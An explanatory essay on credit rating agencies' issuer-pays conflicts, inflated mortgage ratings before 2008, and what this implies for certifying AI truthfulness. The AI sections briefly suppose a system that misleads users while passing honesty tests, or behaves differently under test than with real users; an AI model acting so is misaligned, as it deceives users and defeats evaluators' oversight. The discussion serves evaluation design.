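# Credit rating agencies, issuer-pays conflicts and the certification of AI truthfulness

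## What do credit rating agencies and AI certifiers do, and who pays them?

Credit rating agencies are companies that publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Three American firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business, which is more than a century old. Most of their income comes from the borrowers they rate. Critics have objected to this especially since 2008, when many mortgage securities that the agencies had rated as very safe failed. No outside body certifies AI systems as truthful yet, but one that did could end up in much the same position, taking fees from the companies whose products it judged.

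### Bonds, defaults and letter ratings

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, or issuer, may be a company, a city or a national government. It receives the money up front and promises to pay interest on fixed dates and repay the sum at the end. An issuer that misses a payment is in default, and its bondholders may recover only part of their money, or none.

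A bond issuer knows far more about its own finances than buyers do. A pension fund that owns two thousand different bonds cannot send accountants to every borrower, and a small saver cannot inspect even one. Buyers who cannot tell sound issuers from shaky ones will demand a higher interest rate from all of them, so sound issuers pay more than their own risk warrants. A credible outside opinion saves buyers work and lets sound issuers borrow at lower rates.

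A credit rating is an opinion of a borrower's creditworthiness as of a particular date. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how the large agencies work in its *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), written for Congress after the energy company Enron collapsed. A committee of analysts decides each rating by simple majority vote. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D. (Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on.) Pluses, minuses or numbers mark finer steps. The most important line, between BBB and BB, separates "investment grade" bonds from "speculative" ones. The agencies told the SEC that they do not audit the companies they rate or search for fraud, and that their analysis depends heavily on the quality of the information the issuer gives them.

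### From selling manuals to charging issuers

John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909, in manuals sold to investors. The ratings business stayed small for decades under this investor-pays model. According to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history drawn from the SEC's archives, Moody's never had more than four staff between 1920 and 1935. The agencies switched to charging issuers in stages between 1968 and 1970.

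*Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) lists the reasons usually given for the switch to charging issuers. One is that subscribers could share what they had bought. A rating is only a few letters long, so it was easy to pass on, and photocopiers made it easy to share the reports too. Other investors could also guess a rating from the prices subscribers were paying for bonds. Investors who got the information free did not need to subscribe.

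Another explanation is cost. Bond markets were growing larger and more complicated, and the agencies believed subscriptions no longer paid for the staff they needed. The new fees did pay for more staff. The agencies had once had a handful of analysts, but by 1995 S&P employed 800 and Moody's 560.

The last reason concerns private information. Before 1970 the agencies worked from the same public documents as everyone else, and as Bush notes, their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk. An issuer that has hired an agency has good reason to show it confidential plans and forecasts. When the US SEC restricted selective disclosure by companies in 2000, it exempted rating agencies, provided they used the information only for rating and published the rating. The exemption lasted until 2010.

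Issuers had reason to pay for ratings. Investors will pay more for a good bond when they know more about it, and the fee is small compared with the sum raised. Bush cites an estimate of roughly one billion dollars in fees on several trillion dollars of rated debt. The public also benefited, because everyone could now see a rating at the same time without a subscription.

These reasons come largely from the industry itself, but they have some merit. Copying in particular would be a problem for anyone selling a simple grade to its readers, and a pass mark for an AI system is even easier to repeat than "AA". By 2011, issuer-pays agencies had issued 99 per cent of the outstanding ratings from officially recognised agencies. A few small firms, such as Egan-Jones, were still paid by investors.

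Under the issuer-pays model, investors rely on the rating, but the issuer chooses and pays the agency and can take its business elsewhere. Most participants at the SEC's hearings in November 2002 accepted that this could inflate ratings, but most also thought the agencies had that risk under control.

### How ratings acquired official force

Regulators were using ratings well before the agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told banks to buy only securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade. White (2010), in *Markets*, says rules like this outsource regulators' judgments to the agencies.

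The SEC followed with its net capital rule, which requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account) to keep a cushion against losses. When a broker-dealer calculates its capital, it must reduce the value of the securities it holds by a percentage called the "haircut". If it owns bonds worth $1 million, a hypothetical haircut of 5 per cent lets it count $950,000 towards its capital, while a haircut of 15 per cent lets it count only $850,000. Firms would therefore rather hold bonds with the smaller haircut, and someone has to decide which bonds qualify for it.

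The SEC's first detailed draft of a new rule, at the end of 1972, did not mention rating agencies. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already tied its members' haircuts to ratings, proposed including them during the public consultation. Of the 151 letters the SEC received, 13 mentioned the agencies, and nine of those recommended making their ratings compulsory.

Some SEC staff disliked the idea. Marc Berman, of the Market Regulation Division, preferred current market prices to ratings. The SEC had also just investigated a rating failure. It found that a division of Moody's kept its "prime" rating on the short-term debt of Penn Central, a huge railway company, until three weeks before the company went bankrupt in 1970, although people in the division had known by 1969 that bankruptcy might be near. As late as September 1973, Lee Pickard, the official most involved in drafting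 the rule, was undecided because endorsing ratings would depart from the SEC's "traditional concept of never commenting on a security".

Less than two months later, the SEC published a new draft that included ratings. The final rule, of 26 June 1975, gave lighter haircuts to securities with good ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. The SEC did not define the term, and it named no agency until March 1976, when it identified Moody's, S&P and Fitch in a letter to the investment bank Lehman Brothers. It later explained that the words "nationally recognized" ensured that the market already found the ratings credible. White suspects that officials feared a bogus agency that would give high grades to anyone. This is plausible, but White had no archival evidence for it.

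From then on, a good rating from one of these firms was worth money to an issuer in two ways. It gave buyers information about the bond, and it let regulated buyers hold the bond on easier terms. Scholars call the second benefit a regulatory licence. It comes from rules that require or reward a rating, whether or not the rating is accurate.

The SEC later limited money market funds, which hold very short-term debt, mainly to securities in the two highest short-term rating categories. By 2003 the label "nationally recognised statistical rating organization" (NRSRO) had spread into federal and state law, foreign regulations and private contracts. Before the 2008 crisis there were around 150 rating agencies, and the SEC had recognised ten of them as NRSROs.

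Scholars disagree about how much the 1975 rule mattered. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that it turned the industry into a cartel that could keep its customers even if its ratings lost their informational value. The economic historian Richard Sylla treats the rule as a minor detail and thinks critics undervalue the agencies' work. Banks had been subject to a similar rule since the 1930s, which supports Sylla's view. But *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* reports research showing that an agency which gains NRSRO status soon acquires power over the borrowing costs of the firms it rates, which is hard to reconcile with his view. The SEC's rule cannot have caused the agencies' move to issuer fees, which came at least five years earlier, but it gave official weight to firms that issuers were already paying.

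### What a certificate of AI truthfulness would be

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the fullest proposal for certifying truthfulness. They focused on AI systems that converse with people on many subjects, and worried that such a system could choose whichever statements best served a sale or a campaign and tell them to millions of people at once.

Truthfulness and honesty are different properties, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. An AI system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. If a system mistakes a passing plane for a bird and reports "It's a bird", it is honest but has told the user something false. If it had reported "It's a plane" while believing it saw a bird, the statement would have been true but the system would have been dishonest.

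Evans and colleagues want the standard to rest on truthfulness rather than honesty. A tester can check truthfulness by comparing an AI system's statements with the world, without examining the system's internals. To check honesty, the tester would need to know what the system believes, if it believes anything, and a developer could make that harder by building a system nobody can interpret. If training rewards a system for stating a falsehood and penalizes it for contradicting its own beliefs, the system may also come to believe the falsehood. It would then pass every honesty test while misleading its users.

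No system is right every time, so the proposed standard forbids only negligent falsehoods, which are statements unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised this. The evaluator therefore has to establish how likely the statement is to be false, given everything now known, and whether a comparable system would have done better at the time. In the paper's example, an AI selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one part of it, UVB. The claim was negligent if nearly all other sales systems would answer more accurately when asked about the same hats, or admit that they did not know. On disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, the evaluator could penalise overconfidence and accept a suitably hedged answer.

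A certificate has to cover a whole system, and Evans and colleagues suggest two main measurements for this. One is the average rate of negligent falsehoods over a large set of test conversations. Detecting a fault that appears once in a thousand inputs takes several thousand test inputs, so much of the marking would have to be automatic. A plain average of accuracy would let many half-truths outweigh an outright lie, so they propose scoring each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy)^a, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a larger a puts more weight on gross falsehoods. Two claims of accuracy 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood when a = 1, but it takes eight such claims when a = 3.

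The other measurement tests the worst case by searching for inputs that draw out the most serious falsehoods. Systems probably can't achieve perfection on this test, but they might be able to meet the weaker standard of not lying to defend a mistake when a user asks follow-up questions.

Certification would take place before release. Evans and colleagues pair it with adjudication, in which a body rules on challenged statements after release. Each would make up for gaps in the other. A certifier sees the system only under test, and the system may behave differently with real users. The developer might also release a different version from the one that passed. An adjudicator works from real conversations, but can rule only after a false statement has been made.

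The paper leaves open what kind of body would do this work. It could be a new organisation, a unit inside a company that runs an app store or other platform, an existing standards body, or something decentralised like Wikipedia. Certification could be compulsory within a country or an industry, or it could be optional, with developers seeking a certificate to display and relying on customers to care about it. Optional certification looks much like a bond issuer buying a rating, since the developer is the party with an obvious reason to pay. Compulsory certification would give the certifier a regulatory licence. Evans and colleagues stress a different danger, that political interests might capture the judges of truth and use them for censorship or propaganda.

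As of December 2026, no general certificate of AI truthfulness of this kind is established. Outside evaluators do test AI models, but mostly for other things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers bills in Congress and the states, executive actions and industry plans for independent assessment. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) describes an AI certification launched by the Joint Commission, an American body that sets standards for hospitals. The certification is for health systems and clinics and concerns how they govern AI. The project nearest in subject comes from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which is building a public, auditable test of what leading AI models tell people (*A benchmark for AI to build trust*). The test is a benchmark, so it can rank models without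 passing or failing any of them.

Credit rating and AI certification correspond fairly closely, with two exceptions. AI systems often reach the public through a separate business that deploys them, which has no close counterpart in the bond market. The bond market also doesn't need an adjudicator in the same way, because a borrower eventually either pays or defaults.

| Bond market | AI | Part played |
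|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Developer | Makes the product and wants a good grade. Issuers usually pay for theirs. |
| Rating agency | Certifier | Examines the product and publishes a grade or a pass. |
| Investor | User | Relies on the result without being able to inspect the product. |
| Regulator | Regulator | Decides whether rules require or reward the grade, and who may issue it. |

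## How did ratings become inflated before the 2008 crisis?

The worst rating failures of 2007 and 2008 involved securities backed by home loans. A bank selling these securities could redesign them and ask the agency to rate them again, whereas a company that wants a better rating has to become a safer borrower, which is slow and expensive. Between 2004 and 2007, Moody's and S&P gave investment-grade ratings to the vast majority of these securities issued in the United States. From July 2007, they downgraded thousands of them.

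Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies inflated many ratings and also made many honest forecasting errors. A rating is inflated when it is better than the agency's own evidence and method support. An agency makes an honest forecasting error when it follows its method faithfully but events surprise it, and paying the agency differently might not have prevented that.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) gives the fullest account of what happened inside the agencies. The report followed a two-year bipartisan inquiry and relies heavily on internal emails from Moody's and S&P. The investigators chose which emails to print, so the emails are good evidence that the conduct they describe occurred, but weaker evidence of how common it was.

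### How a mortgage deal got its rating

Suppose a bank has bought $1 billion of home loans. It moves them into a separate legal vehicle, which sells residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) to investors and pays the investors out of the homeowners' monthly payments. These are structured securities, meaning that the bank divides the claims into layers, called tranches, that bear losses in a fixed order. Investors in the lowest tranche lose money first, and those above lose nothing until the lower tranches are gone. If all the investors took equal shares instead, each share would be about as risky as the average loan.

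According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the bank sent the agencies a "loan tape" before the sale. This was usually a spreadsheet listing each loan's size, type and location, its size relative to the value of the house, and the borrower's credit score. The bank also sent its proposed tranches and said which should be investment grade. An agency analyst ran the tape through a model that compared the loans with past ones and estimated how many would fail and how much each failure would cost. These estimates determined the cushion, the share of the pool that had to rank below the AAA securities and absorb losses. With a cushion of 30 per cent, the other 70 per cent could be AAA.

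On the hypothetical $1 billion pool, that makes $700 million of AAA securities. If a second agency asks for a cushion of only 25 per cent, the bank can sell $750 million as AAA. The loans are the same, but the bank now pays the low AAA interest rate on another $50 million.

Bankers and analysts commonly negotiated over the size of the tranches and the cushion. If a plan fell short of the desired rating, the bank could enlarge the bottom tranche or hold back more of the interest income to cover losses, then try again. Some of this bargaining was good for investors, since a bank that added real protection to win a AAA rating was selling a safer security. But the bank was aiming for a rating from the model, and the cheapest way to get it might be to find a risk the model didn't measure.

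A committee at the agency then voted on the ratings. The bank could accept them or appeal, and the agency published them once the bank accepted. The agency normally collected its full fee only if it issued the ratings. Otherwise it might get a smaller break-up fee, or nothing.

Banks could also show the same deal to several agencies and use only the most favourable ratings, a practice known as rating shopping. In 2004 S&P lost a large mortgage deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho. S&P staff learned from the bank that they had required at least 10 per cent more credit support than Moody's, and one wrote that they needed to address this before future deals. In April 2007 a SunTrust Bank employee pressed Moody's in a similar way, complaining that every other agency had reduced its initial figures. Senior managers from both agencies acknowledged at the subcommittee's hearing that rating shopping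 took place.

### Two bonds and one assumption

The size of the cushion depends on how many loans will fail and whether they will fail together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim pays unless both default.

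If the defaults are independent, the chance that both bonds fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The senior claim is therefore one-tenth as likely to fail as either bond. The junior claim fails if either bond does, which has a probability of 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 per cent.

If the two bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10 per cent of the time, and pooling has made nothing safer. In between, with a default correlation of ρ, the chance that the senior claim fails is

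0.01 + 0.09ρ

A correlation of 0.1 raises the senior claim's risk of loss from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 per cent. Investors as a group expect to lose 20 cents of their $2 whatever the correlation. If the bonds are independent, the junior claim bears 19 of those cents and the senior claim bears 1, but if the bonds always default together, each claim bears 10. An agency could therefore estimate each bond's risk perfectly and still badly underestimate the senior claim's risk if it assumed too little correlation.

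Pooling more bonds makes a larger share of the resulting securities appear safe. With three independent bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and three claims on the pool, the top claim fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the middle one 2.8 per cent. Two-thirds of the money is therefore in claims safer than the bonds behind them. Coval and colleagues cite Fitch figures that about 60 per cent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate issues.

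The lower tranches were harder to sell. A banker quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis, said Wall Street solved this problem when it "created the investor". Banks set up collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bought tranches rated mostly BBB or A from many mortgage securities. The banks then divided the CDOs themselves into tranches, and the agencies rated the top ones AAA. In the two-bond example, the junior claim fails 19 per cent of the time. If two such claims from separate pools are combined, a new senior claim on them fails only 3.6 per cent of the time, provided that failures in the two pools are unrelated.

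Mortgage pools had much in common. Many held loans from the same regions and years, and many borrowers could refinance only if house prices rose. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see how much an error in the assumed correlation would matter. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of default over five years, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. They built a CDO from the pools' middle tranches, which were rated only BBB, and the CDO's own middle tranche came out as AAA. When they raised the correlation to 0.4, that tranche fell to B, well into speculative grade, and at 0.6 it fell to C. The top tranches of the original pools fell less, from AAA to the A range at 0.4 and the BBB range at 0.6.

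S&P had little relevant history to guide its choice of correlation for CDOs, so it used assumptions. Richard Gugliada, who had run its CDO group, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that S&P set the figure for mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, compared with 30 for corporate bonds. He said the crisis showed it should have been 80 or 90. Both agencies' CDO models also took the existing ratings of the mortgage securities as given instead of re-examining the underlying mortgages, so any mistakes in those ratings carried over into the CDO ratings.

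S&P may have made this mistake in good faith. It did assume that mortgage securities were more likely to fail together than corporate bonds, and may simply have guessed far too low. Another error is harder to excuse. In March 2006 an outside fund manager wrote to S&P that its newest CDO model treated companies in the same region as slightly correlated if they were in different local industries, and as uncorrelated if they were in the same one. Companies in the same industry should have been the more correlated group. S&P employees already knew about the error and had decided to fix it at the next update.

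### Fees and lost deals

Rating mortgage securities was lucrative. The three big agencies' combined revenue rose from nearly $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. S&P generally charged $40,000 to $135,000 to rate an RMBS and up to $750,000 for a CDO. Its revenue from rating RMBS and mortgage-related CDOs rose from about $64 million in 2002 to $265 million in 2006, according to the subcommittee, and Moody's had similar growth. By 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from structured securities, more than it earned from corporate bonds.

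Managers at Moody's tracked market share closely. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director there, told the subcommittee that managers had to justify "missing" deals if their share fell by even a few percentage points. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, the managing directors of its CDO group were asked by email whether they should worry that its share of deals had slipped to 94 per cent.

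In 2004, S&P managers arranged a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for certain real-estate CDOs because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". The next year Frank Parisi, a director in mortgage research, complained that S&P could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if it did not have to "massage the sub-prime and Alt - A numbers to preserve market share". (Subprime loans went to borrowers with poor credit, and Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income.) Of all the emails that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations printed, Parisi's comes closest to a plain admission of inflation, because he was saying that S&P had delayed a model and bent its numbers for reasons unrelated to credit risk.

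Bankers knew they could take their business to another rating agency. In 2006 a UBS banker heard that S&P was about to become stricter about second mortgages, and warned that the change would kill S&P's home-loan business and might push UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. In February 2007 a Chase banker told Moody's that another agency would rate the same product three notches higher. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into changes to the methodology that should help. Analysts at S&P and Moody's also granted exceptions meant for a single deal, and bankers cited them as precedents on the next.

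Some banks asked Moody's to keep particular analysts off their deals. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who examined deal documents at Moody's, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had both asked for someone other than him. His managing director at the time corroborated the claim. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran Moody's derivatives group, agreed that she had moved analysts off certain banks' deals, but said she did it to protect the analysts from abusive bankers. When senators asked whether she had ever banned a banker instead, she could not recall doing so.

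The CDO Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 shows how these pressures could combine. UBS brought it to S&P in the spring of 2007 and wanted to close within ten days. S&P's analysts complained that the banker had refused three times to model the cash flows by S&P's rules. A senior director wrote that deals from this source were unlikely to perform and that S&P did not have to put up with the lack of cooperation, but the analysts kept working on the deal. One tranche, meant to be rated BBB, was failing S&P's test by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). A day later an analyst reported a mistake that had made S&P's calculation too harsh, and the tranche passed once the mistake was corrected.

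On 10 April S&P gave eight of the nine tranches investment-grade ratings, including three AAA ratings. By October Moody's, which had issued similar ratings, had cut all but one to junk. The CDO went into liquidation in 2008, and by January 2010 all nine tranches had S&P's lowest rating, D, which means default.

The analyst may well have found a real mistake. But if analysts search much harder for errors in deals that fail than in deals that pass, their ratings will be too high on average, even if every correction is right.

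Some evidence suggests that agencies also resisted pressure from banks. When Merrill Lynch agreed in June 2007 to a higher fee on a complex CDO, it said it assumed that Moody's would work with it towards "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's answered that its analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees.

### Too few analysts and too little data

The SEC's staff examined the agencies after the downgrades began, and a legal blog quoted the main findings in July 2008 (Corporate Law and Governance (2008)). The staff found that the agencies had struggled since 2002 with the growing number and complexity of deals. None had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. They had not always disclosed or even documented significant parts of the rating process, and had not always managed conflicts of interest appropriately. The SEC announced that the firms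 had all agreed to broad reforms.

The workload at Moody's had grown far faster than its staff. According to an analyst who joined the CDO group in 1999, seven lawyers then handled 40 to 60 deals a year, or six to nine each. In 2006 about twelve lawyers handled more than 600, or some 50 each. Ray McDaniel, the chief executive, testified that Moody's could not fill its open positions fast enough. That is plausible in a booming market, but Moody's could also have turned down deals.

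S&P analysts had similar complaints. In an April 2007 exchange that Coval and colleagues quote from the SEC's report, one analyst worried that the firm's model did not capture half the risk of a particular deal. She added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

The rating models were old. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while lenders were selling kinds of loans that had barely existed before. Until December 2006, its analysts rated subprime pools without that model, by comparing each new pool with pools that Moody's had already rated. If the earlier ratings were too generous, the new ones would be too.

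S&P bought data, including records on 2.9 million loans in 2005, but told the subcommittee that it got nothing usable for its model before 2006. It said it had dropped the result of one analysis, which predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones, because the result made so little sense. Frank Raiter, who headed S&P's mortgage group until 2005, disputed this account, saying that analysts had developed better methods but management would not pay to put them into use. S&P already rated about 92 per cent of the market, and a better model would not have brought in more revenue.

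Raiter's explanation differs from the usual one, that agencies lowered their standards to win business. An agency that already rates nearly every deal does not need to inflate ratings to earn its fee. It can also spend less on accuracy, because the bank paying for the rating has no reason to demand a better one.

### Old ratings and late downgrades

In July 2006 S&P revised its subprime mortgage model and began requiring about 40 per cent more protection for investment-grade securities. Moody's requirements rose by about 30 per cent between 2003 and 2006. Under S&P's correction, a cushion of 20 per cent of the mortgage pool would rise to 28 per cent, and the share the bank could sell above it would fall from 80 per cent to 72 per cent.

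Both agencies applied their revised models only to new deals. They did not retest the subprime securities they had already rated, even though issuers were paying them to monitor those ratings and many of the securities contained the same kinds of loans as the new deals. For about a year, two AAA securities could have quite different amounts of protection.

The agencies told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the payment records of the older pools were a better guide than a statistical model. This is reasonable for a seasoned pool, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and many borrowers had kept up their payments only while they could refinance or while their low introductory rates lasted. In October 2005, an S&P manager had given other reasons for not re-examining old deals: S&P lacked the staff and the models to do it, and large numbers of rating changes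 could disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts later confirmed to the investigators that these were the real reasons. A senior S&P executive wrote in July 2007 that the monitoring staff had been able to cut a rating only after a security suffered actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time.

The agencies kept rating new deals until just before the mass downgrades of July 2007. In the first week of that month, S&P issued over 1,500 new RMBS ratings, nearly as many as in an average month that spring. On 10 July it put 612 subprime securities on watch for a downgrade, and two days later it downgraded 498 of them. Moody's downgraded 399 securities on 10 July. Many investors were allowed to hold only investment-grade securities and had to sell. The market for subprime securities froze and then collapsed.

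The table shows the share of mortgage securities originally rated AAA that were below investment grade on 8 February 2010, by year of issue and type of loan. The subcommittee prepared the figures using data from BlackRock Solutions, part of the investment firm BlackRock. "Prime" loans went to borrowers with good credit. Borrowers with "option" loans could pay less each month than the interest they owed.

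| Type of loan | Issued 2004 | Issued 2005 | Issued 2006 | Issued 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 11% | 53% | 93% | 91% |
| Option, adjustable rate | 50% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Alt-A, adjustable rate | 17% | 81% | 98% | 96% |
| Alt-A, fixed rate | 10% | 73% | 96% | 98% |
| Prime, adjustable rate | 9% | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| Prime, fixed rate | 3% | 39% | 81% | 92% |

Of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006, 93 per cent were later downgraded to junk, as were 91 per cent of those issued in 2007. These percentages measure downgrades, and an agency could downgrade a security to junk because it now expected losses, before the security had missed a payment to investors.

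By February 2008 Moody's had downgraded at least one tranche in 94.2 per cent of the subprime deals it rated in 2006, but a deal counts even if only its riskiest tranche was cut. Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 alone Moody's downgraded 31 per cent of all the tranches it had rated in CDOs built from mortgage and other consumer-loan securities, and 14 per cent of those originally rated AAA. Many more downgrades followed in 2008.

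### The agencies' explanation

The agencies' main defence is that they, like nearly everyone else, failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. An S&P executive told Congress in September 2007 that some of the agency's historical data, which went back as far as the Great Depression, had proved less useful than before. Large-scale subprime lending was new, and most of the data on it came from a period of rising house prices.

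Others made the same mistake. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, thought it unlikely that house prices would plunge nationwide, although it warned about defaults on risky loans. Bank regulators tied capital requirements to the same ratings. In 2005 a committee of central bankers concluded that the agencies' conflicts of interest were probably no worse for structured securities than for ordinary bonds. The investment banks still held hundreds of billions of dollars of poor assets when the market collapsed, which suggests that not all of them understood what the assets were worth.

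The table also gives the defence some support. Only 11 per cent of the AAA subprime securities from 2004 had fallen to junk by 2010, compared with 92 per cent of the AAA securities from 2007 backed by fixed-rate loans to *prime* borrowers. Issuers paid for the ratings in both years, but houses bought in 2004 had time to gain value before prices fell, unlike those bought in 2007. Lending standards also got worse between those years, so house prices can't explain the whole difference, but they probably explain a lot of it.

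The first problem with the defence is that a AAA security is supposed to survive events that its rater does not expect. An agency could check what a fall in house prices would do without predicting one. Coval and colleagues quote a conference call in March 2007 on which an investment firm asked Fitch about this. Fitch's staff said that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. They said that if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. They were still highly confident in their ratings.

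The agencies had seen some of the trouble coming. McDaniel told Congress that Moody's had been publishing warnings about mortgage lending since July 2003, and S&P published a report titled *Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?* in September 2005. The agencies cite these warnings as evidence of good faith, while the subcommittee treats them as evidence that the agencies ignored their own advice. Investigators also found gloomy emails from 2006, including one from an S&P director who expected things to get "mighty ugly next year". But that director worked in a group that assessed the companies collecting mortgage payments, and the people who rated the securities may have been more optimistic.

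The subcommittee called the issuer-pays conflict one significant cause of the inflated ratings, alongside poor models, thin staffing and rules that pushed regulated investors towards highly rated securities. Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that the FCIC's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Four of the commission's members filed dissenting views. One Moody's managing director wrote in September 2007 that the errors made the firm look incompetent, or as if "we sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a bit of both.

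Forecasting error is a better defence of the ratings issued in 2004 and 2005 than of the decision to leave them unchanged in 2006. By that summer S&P had concluded that new subprime securities needed 40 per cent more protection, but it chose not to check how many of its existing AAA securities would fall short of the new standard.

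## Why did reputation and competition not keep ratings accurate?

The agencies' standard reply to worries about who paid them was that investors use a rating only because they trust the agency, so an agency that misled them would ruin the reputation its business depends on. Standard & Poor's made this argument to the SEC after Enron's collapse, in *Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies in the U.S. Securities Markets* (2002). It had more than 37,000 issuers as customers, and it said that no fee or group of fees was important enough to risk its reputation. In a letter the next year, it called the market the best judge of an agency's credibility.

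There was decent evidence that reputation kept ratings accurate. S&P reported that over 15 years only 0.52 per cent of the issuers it first rated AAA had defaulted, compared with 6.64 per cent of those first rated BBB and 54.38 per cent of those first rated CCC. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, examined whether agencies delayed downgrades to protect paying clients. If they did, the price of a client's bonds would fall well before its rating did. The economists compared about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with bond prices, and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

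All of this evidence predates the height of the mortgage boom. It suggests that reputation restrained the agencies in their older business, which makes its failure to do so with mortgage securities harder to explain.

### Comparing the fee with the risk

Suppose an agency can earn an extra fee, F, by rating a deal better than it deserves. Let p be the chance that investors catch it, and V the value of its business, which it loses a year later if they do. The discount factor, d, is what a dollar received next year is worth today. The agency gains by inflating the rating when

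F > p × d × V

Suppose an agency makes a profit of $2 million a year and has a discount factor of d = 0.9. The value of that profit continuing for ever is V = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, or $20 million. If the agency is offered $1 million for an inflated rating and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, its expected loss is 0.10 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8, or $1.8 million, so it should refuse. If the chance is 4 per cent, the expected loss is only $0.72 million, and inflating the rating is profitable. The fee equals the expected loss when the chance is about 5.6 per cent.

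S&P compared the fee with the whole value of its reputation, but an agency loses that value only if investors catch it inflating a rating, and they may never do so. In the example, the fee is 1 and the reputation is worth 20, so no sensible firm would make the trade if it were sure to be caught.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive essentially the same condition from a fuller model. An agency inflates its ratings whenever its fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. They assume that investors learn nothing while a security keeps paying, but can tell for certain after a default whether the agency lied. The second assumption overstates how strongly reputation deters inflation, because an agency whose AAA security fails can say that it made an honest mistake, and investors can rarely disprove this without seeing its internal emails.

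### What a boom does to the sum

The mortgage boom gave agencies more to lose by refusing a bank the rating it wanted, because they could lose that bank's later deals as well as one large fee. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers, mostly banks, brought 80 per cent of the subprime mortgage deals, an average of nearly 7 per cent each. For CDOs built on subprime deals, 11 arrangers brought 92 per cent. S&P's point about its 37,000 issuers was sound for corporate bonds, but in mortgage securities the agencies had a few very large customers.

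The boom also lowered p. Rising house prices kept even inaccurately rated securities paying, and investors had little performance history to check the ratings against.

Moody's management recognised the problem, at least afterwards. In October 2007 its chief executive circulated a confidential memo, McDaniel (2007), *Credit Policy issues at Moody's suggested by the subprime/liquidity crisis*. It says that agencies compete on price, service and quality, and that quality is the weakest of the three because performance takes so long to measure. It also suggests that standards can slip without dishonesty. Moody's had rated mortgage securities successfully for 24 years, and its managers may have mistaken good luck for competence. A long period without failures makes cheating safer and also leaves honest analysts without the evidence they need to correct their mistakes.

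The effect on V is less obvious, since an agency in a boom also has more future business to lose. Suppose the boom doubles the tempting fee to 2. If the agency expects its yearly profit to stay doubled too, V rises to 40 and the switching point is still 5.6 per cent. If it expects profits to return to normal next year, V stays at 20 and the switching point rises to 11.1 per cent. The agency now inflates ratings even with a 10 per cent chance of being caught, which was enough to deter it before. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* similarly finds, in a model where the value of reputation changes with the economy, that ratings are more likely to be inaccurate in booms than in recessions, but that the difference is smaller if economic conditions tend to persist.

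### How much of the business is really at stake?

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. The agency would lose that other income if investors stopped believing its ratings. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and when its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings for certain. An agency can therefore go through cycles, building up trust with accurate ratings and then using that trust to sell inflated ones.

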